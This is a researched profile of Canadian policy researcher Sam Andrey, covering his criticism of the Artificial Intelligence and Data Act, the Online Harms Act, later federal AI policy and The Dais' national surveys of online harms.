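# Sam Andrey on Canadian AI regulation and online harms policy

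## Sam Andrey, The Dais and the two federal bills

Sam Andrey is a Canadian policy researcher who works on the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) and social media. He is best known as managing director of The Dais, a public policy and leadership think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University (TMU), though he no longer appears to hold that post. While there, he co-wrote national surveys of online harms, and co-wrote and presented criticism of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), the federal government's first attempt at an AI law. AIDA was part of a larger bill, C-27. A second bill, C-63, would have regulated social media platforms. Neither bill became law, but much of Andrey's work on technology responds to what they contained or left out.

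### From student aid to technology policy

Andrey worked in education policy before he turned to technology. He was executive director of the Ontario Undergraduate Student Alliance, which lobbies the province for students, and policy manager for the Ontario Student Assistance Program, which provides grants and loans. He then served Ontario's minister of education as director of policy and chief of staff. Toronto Metropolitan University's directory of experts lists these positions, along with a science degree from the University of Waterloo and teaching in public policy at TMU and George Brown College. His arguments about AI are mostly about which harms a statute should cover, whom it should bind and who should enforce it.

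Andrey joined TMU, then called Ryerson University, as director of policy and research at the Leadership Lab, which Karim Bardeesy had co-founded in 2017. In *So long, and thanks for everything*, Bardeesy (2025) credits Andrey and a colleague, Shoaib Ahmed, with helping to launch and build the Lab.

The Lab's work on digital policy ran largely through the Cybersecure Policy Exchange, a project it led jointly with the Rogers Cybersecure Catalyst, the university's cybersecurity centre. The Exchange's *Rogers Cybersecure Catalyst, Ryerson Leadership Lab & RBC Launch the Cybersecure Policy* (2020) announced the project's first policy agenda, which was published in July 2020 and drew on a survey of 2,000 Canadians. The Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) confirms that it supported the project financially through its partnership with the Catalyst, and the project described itself as "powered by RBC". RBC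 has its own stake in privacy and AI law, so the funding is relevant to readers of the Exchange's reports, although it is not in itself evidence that the bank shaped any finding.

The Dais is a merger of the Leadership Lab and the Brookfield Institute for Innovation + Entrepreneurship, which Sean Mullin founded at the same university in 2015 to study how Canadians could prepare for a changing economy. The university announced on January 12, 2023, that Bardeesy would lead the combined organization, according to Toronto Metropolitan University's *Leadership Lab and Brookfield Institute to merge* (2023). It took the name The Dais that May. At the launch, Bardeesy said it should "create bold policy solutions backed by data-driven research" (Toronto Metropolitan University, 2023). The Dais researches technology, education and the economy, and runs leadership courses and public events.

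Several senior people at The Dais had worked in Ontario politics. According to biographies on its website in April 2024, Bardeesy had been deputy principal secretary to Premier Kathleen Wynne, Mark Hazelden had directed economic policy for the premier's office, and André Côté had advised a deputy premier. Andrey had also spent years in a minister's office.

Bardeesy left in May 2025 after winning a seat in the federal Parliament. Côté became interim executive director and had dropped "interim" from his title by the summer of 2026. Andrey left the post of managing director sometime between April 2024, when The Dais listed him in that role, and July 2026, when The Dais' *Our Team* omitted him and listed Hazelden as managing director. Côté (2026), in *Take our reader survey and help shape what's next*, had already introduced this as a new role for Hazelden. Andrey was also missing from the experts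 named in The Dais' *Media and Brand Toolkit* in March 2026, but this is weak evidence that he had left by then, since the list also omitted Hazelden, who was only on leave. The university's undated expert directory still gives Andrey the title and looks out of date.

Andrey rarely published alone. The Canadian Paediatric Society (2026), for example, lists Angus Lockhart and Mahtab Laghaei before him when citing the 2024 survey of online harms. The Dais has continued to take positions since he left the staff list, but those are the institution's and don't necessarily reflect his work.

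### Bill C-27 and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

A Canadian federal bill must pass the House of Commons and the Senate and receive royal assent to become law. In the House, members first vote on the bill's general principle at second reading. A committee then hears witnesses and may amend the text line by line before a final vote.

The government introduced Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, in June 2022. Its sponsor was the minister responsible for Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department whose job includes promoting Canadian industry. Part 1 of the bill was a new privacy law for the private sector. AIDA was Part 3, so the AI rules could move only as fast as the privacy rules did. The Hill Times, an Ottawa newspaper, reported that members approved the bill at second reading on April 24, 2023. It then went to the House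 of Commons committee on industry and technology (the Industry committee).

AIDA would have placed most of its duties on "high-impact systems", but the 2022 text left that term to be defined in later regulations, so companies could not tell from the bill whether it would cover their products. According to ISED, outside groups and members of Parliament most consistently asked for more clarity. The minister, François-Philippe Champagne, told the committee on September 26, 2023 that he would consider amendments. Two days later the committee passed a motion demanding the drafts. He sent an overview on October 3 and, later that autumn, the full text of the AIDA amendments with a guide to them.

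The amendments would have defined a high-impact system by its intended use. A system would qualify if at least one of its intended uses fell into one of seven classes:

1. Employment decisions, from recruitment and hiring to pay, promotion and termination.
2. Decisions about whether to provide a service to a person, what kind, at what cost and with what priority.
3. The use of biometric information to identify people, except where they consent to an identity check, or to assess their behaviour or state of mind.
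4. The moderation of content on online platforms such as search engines and social media, and the ranking of that content.
5. Health care and emergency services, apart from medical devices, which Health Canada already reviews.
6. Decisions by courts and administrative bodies about people who appear before them.
7. Assistance to police and other peace officers in enforcing the law.

Cabinet could have added, changed or removed classes by regulation, after weighing how severe and widespread the harm might be, who would bear it, and whether another law already dealt with it. The sixth and seventh classes would have applied to companies that sell or run such systems for courts and police, but not to government itself. Federal departments stayed under a separate Treasury Board directive on automated decisions.

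Class 4 would have extended AIDA into platform regulation by covering recommendation systems, the software that decides which posts a platform shows to each user. ISED accepted that bias in such a system might not immediately damage any one person's health or livelihood, but argued for including these systems because of the broad effects on fairness and autonomy. This argument is close to the idea of collective harm, meaning harm to a group that may not be visible in any single member's case. Collective harm became central to Andrey and his colleagues' criticism of the bill.

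The original text had placed the duties on a loosely defined "person responsible", and the amendments split them among three kinds of company. The developer of an underlying machine learning model would have had to take measures concerning the data used to build it and write a model card, a document that describes the model for those who build on it. The company that put a high-impact system on the market would have had to assess the effects of both intended and reasonably foreseeable uses, make sure the system worked reliably even in adverse conditions, and build in a way for humans to oversee it. The company that operated the system would have had to provide that oversight, give users a way to report problems, and respond to incidents. All three would have had to keep records and take steps against the risks of harm and "biased output", a term ISED tied to the Canadian Human Rights Act's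 protection from discrimination.

The incident rule was the strictest of these. If a system caused or nearly caused serious harm such as death or injury, or if the safeguards against such harm turned out not to work, the operator would have had to file a report and shut the system down until someone fixed it.

Champagne also proposed rules for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, which are designed for use in many fields, including ones their developers did not foresee. Before release, a company would have had to assess and reduce foreseeable risks, test whether its safeguards worked, and have a qualified third party check its compliance. If the system produced text, images, audio or video, the company would also have had to make "best efforts" to let the public recognize the output as AI-made, either unaided or with free software. ISED chose that softer standard because watermarking,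 which hides a detectable signal in the output, was still unreliable. Operators of any AI system, high-impact or not, would have had to ensure that it promptly identified itself as AI where people might mistake it for a human.

The minister and an AI and Data Commissioner would have enforced AIDA. The amendments moved the powers to investigate and audit from the minister to the commissioner, who could have entered premises, copied data and tested systems. But the commissioner would still have been part of ISED, and the minister would have kept the power to order a company to fix a problem. Some of those consulted had objected that a department charged with economic development would have a conflict of interest as a regulator, and the amendments only partly addressed this objection. The Dais' *Online Harms* includes the think tank's submission to the Industry committee on what AIDA needed.

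### Bill C-63 and the Online Harms Act

The platform bill came later and from a different minister. Arif Virani, the justice minister, introduced Bill C-63 on February 26, 2024, after an earlier plan had met with objections. In July 2021 the government had proposed that platforms take all reasonable measures to identify five kinds of harmful content, make some of it inaccessible in Canada, and report certain illegal material to the police and the intelligence service. Most respondents to the consultation supported having some law. But many feared this one would damage free expression, privacy and the rights of marginalized groups, according to Benmoussa, Chénier and colleagues (2024), in *Legislative Summary of Bill C-63*, written for the Library of Parliament. The government then appointed twelve experts, who in 2022 recommended that platforms instead assess the risks their own services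 create, act to reduce them, and report on what they had done.

C-63 followed much of that advice. It named seven categories of harmful content. Three concerned children: content that sexually victimizes a child or revictimizes a survivor, content used to bully a child, and content that induces a child to self-harm. Another was intimate content shared without consent, including sexual deepfakes (realistic images or videos made or altered by AI). The other three were content that stirs up hatred, content that incites violence, and content that incites terrorism or violent extremism.

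False news and impersonation were not on the list, though Andrey's surveys count both as online harms. The omission was very likely deliberate, since the expert group had spent one of its sessions on disinformation. Because false news was left out, public alarm about it in a survey does not by itself show support for what C-63 would have done.

The bill would have applied to social media services, including livestreaming and adult sites where users upload the content. The Government of Canada's *Proposed Bill to address Online Harms* sets out three duties:

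- A duty to act responsibly, by reducing users' risk of exposure to the seven kinds of content, with tools for flagging posts and blocking other users.
- A duty to protect children, through special protections on the service.
- A duty to make certain content inaccessible, which covered only child sexual abuse material and intimate content shared without consent.

The Online Harms Act's removal duty would have been narrow, which matters for the free expression debate. For hateful or violent posts, the Act would have required platforms to manage risk across their services and publish reports about it, but platforms would have had no general duty to take down each post.

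A new Digital Safety Commission would have overseen and enforced these rules. A Digital Safety Ombudsperson would have supported and advocated for users and victims, and a Digital Safety Office would have given both administrative support. The Commission would have been a separate body, whereas AIDA's commissioner would have worked inside the sponsoring department.

All of this was in Part 1. Part 2 would have created a new hate crime offence and raised the maximum sentences for hate propaganda. Part 3 would have let people seek remedies for online hate speech under the Canadian Human Rights Act, and Part 4 would have changed how internet companies report child sexual abuse material. Benmoussa and colleagues note that Parts 2 and 3 closely resembled an earlier bill, C-36, which died when Parliament was dissolved for an election in August 2021. Opposition to "the online harms bill" could therefore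 mean opposition to the criminal and human rights provisions, which put no duties on platforms.

### Prorogation and after

Parliament was prorogued on January 6, 2025. Prorogation ends a session without an election, and unfinished government bills die on the Order Paper, the House's list of pending business. C-27 was still before the Industry committee, two and a half years after its introduction, and C-63 had not passed second reading. Neither had reached the Senate. An election followed in April, before the House sat again, so members had no new session in which to revive the bills.

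Bill C-63 died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, as The Tyee's *How Age Restricting Social Media May Play Out* (2026) reports. The Government of Canada attributes the bill's end to the "dissolution" of Parliament that month, but dissolution, which triggers an election, did not happen until March.

The government then treated the two subjects differently. The Investigative Journalism Foundation reported that Evan Solomon, who became Canada's AI minister after the election, said he would put the economic benefits of AI ahead of regulating its risks. Platform regulation returned on June 10, 2026 with Bill C-34, which would enact a Digital Safety Act. The law firm BLG (2026) describes the bill as broader than C-63 because it also covers AI chatbot services. *The Digital Safety Act is here. Canada must get this done*, from The Dais, urged Parliament to pass the bill quickly.

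## The AI bill: which harms count, who is covered and who enforces

Andrey contributed to three critiques of AIDA, but only his testimony to Parliament was solely his own work. The earliest critique, *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights* (Tessono, Stevens and colleagues, 2022), appeared in November 2022 and called for public consultation, an independent regulator and coverage of government. Andrey was the last of its six named authors. On November 2, 2023, he appeared for The Dais before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, whose *Evidence* (2023) contains his opening statement and answers.

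The third is *Submission on the Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023), by The Dais and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a McGill University research group that had also worked on the 2022 report. It followed an October roundtable of over 30 people from universities, civil society and industry. Andrey attended, but the two institutions took sole responsibility for the text. Both Andrey and the institutions were responding to the original bill and the minister's October outline of changes, because the full amendments didn't reach the committee until November 28.

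### Harm to individuals and harm to groups

The scope of AIDA's duties to reduce harm and biased output depended on how it defined those terms. Harm meant "physical or psychological harm to an individual", damage to an individual's property, or an individual's economic loss. Biased output also concerned individuals and had to involve a prohibited ground of discrimination, such as race or sex.

The argument for adding collective harm rests on the definition, because a duty to reduce harm covers only what the statute counts as harm. Some AI systems harm people in ways that no individual can prove, because the pattern appears only in comparisons of whole populations. The Dais and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy gave as examples racial profiling and Cambridge Analytica, the firm that used Facebook data to profile voters. Other harms may have no identifiable individual victim. Andrey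 named election interference, harm to the environment and collective harms to children. On this argument, if these harms are real and the definition misses them, Parliament should extend it to groups and communities.

Harm from an AI system can be hard to prove. Suppose a lender's system screens 10,000 creditworthy applicants from each of two neighbourhoods and wrongly refuses 5% of them in the first and 7% in the second, or 500 people and 700. At the first neighbourhood's error rate, 200 fewer people in the second would have been refused, but nobody can tell which 200. For any one of the 700, the probability that the gap explains the refusal is 200 in 700, or about 29%. That falls short of the standard a Canadian civil court normally applies, which is that a claim must be more likely true than not. Showing that the gap is real also takes a large sample. Checking 100 applicants from each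 neighbourhood would find about five wrongful refusals in the first and seven in the second, a difference that chance easily produces. With 10,000 from each, chance would very rarely produce a gap this large.

The rule on biased output might not help these applicants, because neighbourhood is not a prohibited ground unless it is a proxy for one, such as race. AIDA might still have covered them, since each of the 200 suffered an economic loss, and a company assessing its risks in advance could compare error rates without proving any single case. Defining harm as harm to individuals causes more trouble later, when someone complains or a regulator has to show that harm occurred. Election interference is the clearer gap, because a false story can distort a vote without harming any identifiable voter's body, mind, property or income.

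The federal government could have copied wider wording from its own Directive on Automated Decision-Making for departments, which refers to effects on "individuals or communities". The roundtable's participants acknowledged that harm to a group can be hard to determine. They also listed many overlooked harms, including software that underpays workers, the energy use of data centres and working conditions for content moderators abroad. The two institutions proposed no threshold for deciding how much of this a company would have to assess.

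Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer at McCarthy Tétrault, thought the definition was already too loose. In *Pulling the Plug on Federal AI Laws*, a 2024 paper for the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, he warned that any economic loss, or even hurt feelings, might meet it. Adding communities would make that problem worse. But Sookman also ranked misinformation on digital platforms among the greatest risks to democracy, and he wanted Parliament to deal with it in a separate law that weighed freedom of speech. His disagreement with Andrey on this point is therefore mostly about which statute to use.

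The minister's amendments would have partly addressed collective harms by making them a factor in choosing which systems to regulate. Before adding a class of high-impact system, Cabinet would have had to consider adverse effects on the economy and on "any other aspect of Canadian society".

### Which systems and which institutions

The original bill left high-impact systems undefined and covered only systems that process "data related to human activities", while the privacy part of Bill C-27 defined a different term, "automated decision system". Tessono and colleagues warned that someone harmed by a system might have recourse under one part of the bill but not the other. They wanted a single definition based on what systems produce, such as predictions and recommendations, because a list of techniques would soon be out of date and companies could avoid it by renaming their products.

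When the minister proposed his list of seven classes, The Dais and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy welcomed it as an improvement on letting companies judge their own systems. They still asked for three changes:

- The statute should set out the factors for deciding what counts as high-impact, along with a minimum list that regulations could extend.
- Systems below that level should carry basic transparency and accountability duties, without burying small firms in paperwork.
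- The most dangerous uses should be illegal.

The model was the European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses, regulates high-risk ones heavily, requires disclosure for others such as deepfakes, and adds no new duties for the rest. For example, the two institutions thought the law should prohibit software that claims to read a person's state of mind from their face or body, which they considered pseudoscience. The minister would have regulated it as high-impact instead.

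They also worried that the list was now too specific and might leave out financial services. Sookman thought its class for decisions about services would cover banking and insurance. If informed readers disagree about whether a bill covers banks, its drafting needs work. Sookman added that the listed classes had no minimum level of risk, so almost any software used in hiring could qualify. AI Governance & Safety Canada, a non-profit focused on the risks of advanced AI, instead wanted to expand the list. In *Feedback on the Minister’s amendments and updated recommendations* (2024), it called for including dangerous capabilities, such as deception or unprompted self-modification, whatever the system's intended use.

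AIDA also treated government differently from business, which Andrey called a "double standard". A company selling facial recognition to a police force would have had to assess and reduce the system's risks, but the force using it would have had no duties under the Act. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) had already used Clearview AI's face recognition service unlawfully, and the Department of National Defence had used two AI-driven hiring services. The Directive was a weak substitute because it left out internal uses such as hiring and was not legally enforceable.

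In 2022, Tessono and colleagues wrote that there was "no legal or constitutional reason" to exempt federal institutions from AIDA, and asked Parliament to extend it to all of them. By November 2023, The Dais and the McGill centre accepted that AIDA was a private-sector law, based on the federal power over trade and commerce. They asked instead for separate legislation covering the public sector and political parties, after proper consultation. Andrey told the committee that adding government to the bill "would not be an easy amendment job", partly because a commissioner inside ISED would be badly placed to oversee other departments.

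The new route had the same goal but meant waiting for another bill. AI Governance & Safety Canada rejected that route and wanted the exemptions for government and national security removed from AIDA itself. Even Sookman called it unfortunate that the listed classes didn't apply directly to the public sector. A federal law could have bound the RCMP but would still have left a gap, because most municipal police forces answer to provincial law.

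### Who enforces

The commissioner would have shared ISED's conflict of interest between promoting AI and regulating it, because the minister would have chosen this public servant and decided which powers to delegate. Andrey and his co-authors thought such an official would find it hard to act against the minister's interests. Their prediction was based on incentives and was never tested, because AIDA never took effect. Many others shared the concern, including Sookman and AI Governance & Safety Canada, who disagreed with each other about almost everything else in the bill but both criticized the commissioner's lack of independence.

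According to The Dais and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, ISED argued in its defence that policymakers and administrators need to work closely together because AI changes quickly. This is reasonable for a bill that left most of its detail to regulations, since officials would learn from enforcement which rules needed fixing. But officials can cooperate without one minister appointing the enforcer. The two institutions suggested that the government keep making policy through laws and regulations while an independent commissioner enforced them.

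How independent a regulator is depends partly on who appoints it. Canada has three main methods:

- **Parliamentary appointment.** The government consults all party leaders, and the House of Commons, the Senate or both approve the choice. The Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner hold office this way.
- **Governor in Council appointment.** A minister recommends someone to Cabinet after an open selection process, and the Governor General formally makes the appointment. The Commissioner of Competition is an example.
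- **Ministerial appointment.** The responsible minister approves the choice alone, as AIDA proposed.

Andrey preferred a parliamentary appointment but would have accepted an "imperfect" one by the Governor in Council. His position and the 2023 submission's were simpler than the 2022 report's proposal.

| Proposal | Regulator | Appointment | How a case could start |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA as introduced | Commissioner inside ISED | Minister | Minister has reasonable grounds to believe a company broke the law |
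| Tessono and colleagues, 2022 | Privacy Commissioner with new powers, a new AI tribunal, or the privacy tribunal planned in Bill C-27 | Commissioner to be an agent of Parliament | Under the Privacy Commissioner option, the regulator's own inquiries |
| Andrey, November 2023 | Commissioner independent of the minister | Parliament, or at least Cabinet | Individual complaints and pre-emptive audits |
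| The Dais and Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2023 | Commissioner with a well-resourced office | Parliament, or failing that Cabinet | Complaints from individuals or groups, and pre-emptive audits |

The 2022 paper also called for an independent body that could restrict, withdraw and recall AI systems, much as the food inspection agency does with contaminated products. By 2023 the proposals no longer included the tribunal. Andrey noted that others had suggested giving the job to the Privacy Commissioner. He said he could see both sides, because the office had expertise and infrastructure but the risks of AI go beyond privacy. He also wanted any new regulator to be able to share information with other commissioners, since an investigation might involve both privacy and competition law.

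Sookman proposed instead to leave enforcement with the regulators that already know each field. Health Canada would handle medical AI, the financial regulator would handle banks, and human rights commissions would handle discrimination, with extra money and staff where needed. Andrey had told the committee that any AI regulator would have to build "deep expertise" in many parts of the economy, which is the problem Sookman's plan tries to solve. Existing regulators would already have some of that expertise, but an AI system that fits none of their mandates could go unregulated.

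Complaints and audits matter as much as appointments. AIDA gave individuals no way to complain, and the minister needed "reasonable grounds" before acting, which Andrey called a very high bar. The legal test is lower than that, since it requires less than proof that a breach probably occurred. But in practice the minister would have struggled to find any grounds when no one could file a complaint and the regulator couldn't inspect without suspicion. Complaints alone would not have been enough either. In the lending example, a refused applicant can't see the other 19,999 decisions, so only an audit of the whole system would reveal the gap. If collective harm is the concern, pre-emptive audits are therefore the more important of Andrey's two additions.

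Another weakness of the bill was that it would have let a company under suspicion audit itself or hire and pay an outside auditor. Tessono and colleagues cited a two-year study of environmental audits, which found that auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool than when the audited firm paid them. They concluded that companies should not choose the auditor, pay the auditor directly or set the audit's scope.

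That study is good evidence about incentives, but pollution is easier to measure than the fairness of an AI system. Andrey told the committee that AI auditing was not yet a codified practice and that it was unclear whether computer scientists, accountants or lawyers should do it. Independent auditors would still need standards to apply. The minister's later amendments let the commissioner conduct audits directly, which would have partly addressed the conflict of interest.

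### Whether rules help businesses adopt AI

In November 2023, Andrey argued that responsible rules would lead more Canadian businesses to use AI, citing Statistics Canada data showing that only about 4% did. He reasoned that companies hesitate to buy tools that might get them into trouble. Small and medium-sized firms in particular lack lawyers to check, so a law that made sellers prove their products safe would give buyers some assurance. The 4% figure is now three years old and does not show current adoption.

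The main difficulty came from The Dais' own research. At the same hearing, Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay, a Bloc Québécois MP, said a Dais report from the previous month had found that only 2% of companies cited security or privacy concerns, and fewer still cited legal obstacles. Many lacked the information to judge whether AI would be profitable. Savard-Tremblay then asked why Quebec had a higher adoption rate, and Andrey's answer did not address the 2% figure. Both positions could be right if firms consider legal risk only when they are close to buying. But the survey result, as the MP described it, suggests that legal uncertainty was a minor barrier in 2023.

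Sookman (2026) disputed the argument in *AI Regulation in Canada*, his testimony to the same committee. In his experience of negotiating technology contracts, prospective laws such as AIDA slowed deals and sometimes stopped them, because the parties couldn't agree on who would bear the risk. He said that AI deployment had accelerated while Canada had no federal AI law, and that the European Union's stricter rules had produced no measurable advantage in trust or adoption. He added that lawyers were using AI heavily even though it was known to invent facts.

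This shows that adoption does not have to wait for legislation. It is weaker evidence that legislation would have no benefit, because AI tools also became much more capable over the same period and adoption might have risen with or without a law. Andrey's claim is plausible for small buyers in sensitive fields, but neither he nor Sookman offered a comparison that isolates the effect of a law.

### Amend the bill or start again

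On November 2, an MP asked the witnesses to rate AIDA out of ten. Most gave it a one or two. Andrey said "maybe a three" and called the bill well intended but in need of a lot of improvement. Several other witnesses wanted Parliament to withdraw AIDA or separate it from the privacy bill, as 45 organizations and experts had asked in an open letter. Andrey presented his proposals as changes to make if AIDA went ahead.

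Sookman argued for waiting in a June 2024 paper. The committee had by then begun its clause-by-clause review, and he thought it had too little time to assess amendments that had greatly expanded the bill. Most G7 countries were still deciding how to regulate AI. A mid-sized market with unusual rules might receive new products later, or not at all. He suggested that Microsoft chose to invest £2.5 billion in data centres in Britain partly because Britain had refused to rush regulation, but companies choose such sites for many reasons, so the investment is weak evidence for waiting.

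AI Governance & Safety Canada urged the committee in March 2024 to fix the bill and pass it. The group called the minister's amendments "commendable" and reduced its remaining demands to five. It wrote that Canadians did "not have the luxury of waiting for another bill", because AI was already causing harm and leading companies were racing to build systems smarter than people. Its warning about delay has proved sound, since AIDA lapsed in January 2025 and no general AI bill appears to have replaced it by early December 2026. It is unclear whether an amended AIDA would have worked, because so much depended on regulations that nobody had written.

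### Federal AI policy since AIDA

Evan Solomon took a lighter approach as AI minister. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Canada still has no meaningful AI regulation* quotes him as wanting to move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". The left-leaning think tank criticized this approach for leaving privacy and human rights unprotected. According to Unpublished's *Evan Solomon Wants Canada to Trust AI. Can We Trust Evan Solomon?*, Solomon said any rules must be "light, tight, and right", because overregulation can drive companies and capital away.

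He opened a 30-day consultation in September 2025. More than 11,000 people took part, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). AIDA had far less public input before it was introduced. The resulting strategy, AI for All, appeared on June 4, 2026. It promises new legislation over five years (Schmitz, 2026, *Legislative, regulatory changes are coming*). But the law professor Michael Geist (2026) found no plan for AI-specific regulation in it. He wrote in *Evan Solomon* that the government would rely on updated privacy rules and had put off many of the hard choices.

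Andrey and the government's strategy both tie AI adoption to trust. In *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), Mark Carney promised to "build trust" so that Canadians could use AI with confidence, and Solomon linked that confidence to helping businesses adopt it. Andrey had argued that an AI law would help build that trust, but the government is trying to build it mostly through spending, privacy law and narrower rules.

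Those narrower rules began arriving within weeks. Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* that a long-awaited privacy bill came before the summer break. Bill C-34 would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly", reduce the risk of harmful content and have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to paNOW's *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded AI Governance & Safety Canada, called it an important first step whose value would depend on the details. Ridder (2026) reported in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* that Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, wanted Ottawa to go further on chatbots' tendency to flatter users. These chatbot duties would not cover an employer's hiring software or a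 police force's facial recognition, two of the uses at the centre of the AIDA debate.

In July the government began consulting on the transparency of AI systems, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Human or AI bot?* (2026). In September Solomon affirmed that Canada would have a technology "super-regulator" (Nichols, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*, 2026). Giving it strong powers would address only half of Andrey's criticism of AIDA's commissioner, because he was equally concerned with who would appoint the regulator. Solomon has since spoken more about safety. *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’* (Jäger, 2026) reports that on November 10 he raised concerns about the "frontier of AI" and called Canadians' safety the government's "number one priority".

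A brief search found no statement by Andrey on federal AI policy since January 2025. The Dais' *Submission to the Consultation on Canada’s Renewed AI Strategy* described AI adoption as limited outside large firms and public trust in AI as low, and called for "transparent and trusted institutions". This is close to what Andrey told the committee in 2023, but it is the think tank's position and not evidence of his current views.

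## What the surveys show about online harms, AI and support for regulation

The Survey of Online Harms in Canada is a series of national polls that Andrey began leading in 2019. The polls cover what people see and experience on social media, which false claims they believe, and what they want governments to do. The sixth and latest edition dates from early 2025, and The Dais does not appear to have published another in 2026.

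### Six surveys since 2019

The first three surveys took place in August 2019, May 2020 and March 2021, with 2,000 to 3,000 respondents each. The fourth, which Andrey (2023) reported in *Survey of Online Harms in Canada*, covered 2,022 people in October 2022 and is the only recent one that Andrey wrote up alone. The fifth, which Lockhart, Laghaei and Andrey (2024) reported in *Survey of Online Harms in Canada 2024*, covered 2,501 people in April 2024. The sixth is The Dais' *Survey of Online Harms in Canada 2025* (2025). The Dais presented it as Angus Lockhart's work in the newsletter announcing it, *2025 Survey of Online Harms Finds that Canadians Want Action* (2025), so its findings are best credited to The Dais and not to Andrey.

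The sixth survey took place just after Bill C-63 died, but the sources differ on the month. The report says February 2025, while Pollara's *The Dais (TMU) releases Sixth National Survey on Online Harms* (2025) says the polling firm and The Dais interviewed 2,502 residents aged 16 and older from January 20 to 27. January is more likely, since the report places the survey around the time of the Los Angeles wildfires and before the trade dispute with the United States escalated.

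The fourth and fifth surveys ran online in English and French, using a panel recruited by the polling company Leger. Leger invited a random sample of the panel and set quotas for region, language, age and gender. The researchers then weighted the answers to match the census, so that people from underrepresented groups counted for slightly more. They weighted the sixth survey the same way.

Weighting can't correct for every difference between online panel members and the public. Panel members may well spend more time online than others of the same age and region, and so see more harmful content. The reports give a margin of error of two percentage points, but that figure applies to a random sample of the same size, and the margin is much wider for small groups.

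The federal government supported the fourth and fifth surveys through its Digital Citizen Contribution Program while it was preparing or promoting online harms legislation. The Dais says it accepts money only if it keeps full editorial control. Both reports print their questions, so readers can check the wording.

### Seeing harmful content and being a target of it

Far more people see harmful content than report being a target of it.

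| What respondents reported | Earlier survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Saw hate speech at least a few times a week | 22% (2022) | 27% |
| Saw impersonation or identity fraud at least a few times a week | 19% (2022) | 22% |
| Saw promotion of violence at least a few times a week | 15% (2022) | 18% |
| Saw deepfakes at least a few times a week | 23% (2024) | 30% |
| Saw deepfakes at least a few times a year | 60% (2024) | 67% |
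| Were ever a target of hate speech | 10% (2024) | 12% |
| Were ever a target of harassment that made them fear for their safety | 8% (2024) | 8% |
| Ever had intimate images shared without their consent | 4% (2024) | 5% |

False news was the most common harm. Three-quarters of respondents in 2025 had seen news at least a few times a year that they immediately suspected was false, and 71% had believed a story and later found out it was false.

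Respondents reported how often they see harmful content, but only whether they had *ever* been a target of it, so the figures on being a target can't show whether the past year was worse than the one before. The question on being a target of hate speech was about hatred against a group the respondent identifies with, which need not involve a message sent to that person.

Some of the changes are also too small to rely on. In random samples of this size, a rise from 4% to 5% could easily be due to chance, and the rise from 10% to 12% is borderline. Chance would very rarely produce a rise from 22% to 27%.

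The size of the recent increase also depends on the starting year. The share who saw hate speech at least a few times a month fell from 48% in 2019 to 41% in 2022, so the increase began from a low point. About half of that 41% saw it only monthly, according to the Leadership Lab's *Four in ten Canadians are exposed to online hate speech* (2023).

People also use the term "hate speech" more loosely than the law does. When Andrey asked for a recent example in 2022, about a third of the answers described things that may not qualify, such as harmful comments about politicians, celebrities or COVID-19 restrictions. The 27% is therefore not an estimate of how many Canadians see illegal content. The trend can still be meaningful, because people probably use the term in much the same way from one survey to the next.

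The Dais found that hate speech was 50% to 100% more common for racialized people, recent immigrants, people with disabilities and 2SLGBTQ+ people. The report's summary describes this as the rate of encountering hate speech, but the detailed findings present it as the rate of being a target. The second reading fits the earlier data better, because the gap in seeing hate speech was much smaller in 2024, when 71% of respondents with a visible minority identity had seen it, compared with 61% of white respondents.

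Figures for single communities are less reliable. The share of Black respondents who said they had been targets was 25% in 2022 and 14% in 2024, but the 2022 figure came from only 54 people. In the 2024 report, 43% of Jewish respondents said they had been targets, which is nine or ten people out of 22. Anyone who quotes that figure should also give the sample size, which the report discloses.

### Counting deepfakes that people notice

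The 67% who said they had seen deepfakes had noticed something they took to be one. The figure leaves out anyone who saw only convincing fakes, and it includes some people who mistook other images for AI. Lockhart and colleagues found that some respondents confused deepfakes with genuine photos edited by hand. A survey can't show which error is larger. As fakes become more realistic, reported exposure could fall while real exposure rises.

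Age differences are hard to interpret for the same reason. In 2024, 74% of people under 30 said they had seen a deepfake, compared with 49% of those over 60. Older people may see fewer deepfakes, or they may recognize fewer of the ones they see.

A separate Dais study shows how much estimates of deepfake exposure depend on the survey method. *Human or AI?* (Lockhart and Tessono, 2025) found that 47% of Canadians saw deepfakes at least weekly in the autumn of 2024, double the earlier figure it cited. But the survey that followed in January put the share at 30%. Exposure is unlikely to have doubled in a few months and then fallen by a third. The study required a Facebook account and the Chrome browser on a desktop computer, and participants apparently answered after scrolling through a feed that contained AI-generated posts. Either the requirements or the feed could have raised the 47% figure.

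The internet registry CIRA (2026) found that 53% of Canadians had encountered AI-generated fake content in the past year, lower than The Dais' 67% even though AI tools had improved in the meantime. The rise from 60% to 67% is therefore better evidence than either number alone, because The Dais measured both in the same series.

### The misinformation index

The surveys measure belief in false information with eight statements, which respondents rate from "definitely true" to "definitely not true" or answer with "don't know". In 2022, six of the statements were false:

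- Climate change is natural and humans do not cause it.
- A group is trying to replace native-born Canadians with immigrants who share its politics.
- Bill Gates is using a vaccine to implant tracking microchips.
- Hydroxychloroquine is proven to cure or prevent COVID-19.
- Russia invaded Ukraine to protect people from a neo-Nazi movement.
- The United States is training birds in Ukraine to spread disease among Russians.

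The other two were true: COVID-19 vaccines do not affect fertility, and climate change is increasing the number of natural disasters. Each correct answer earns one point, whether the respondent chose "somewhat" or "definitely". People with six to eight points have "low" belief in misinformation, those with three to five are in the middle, and those with two or fewer have "high" belief.

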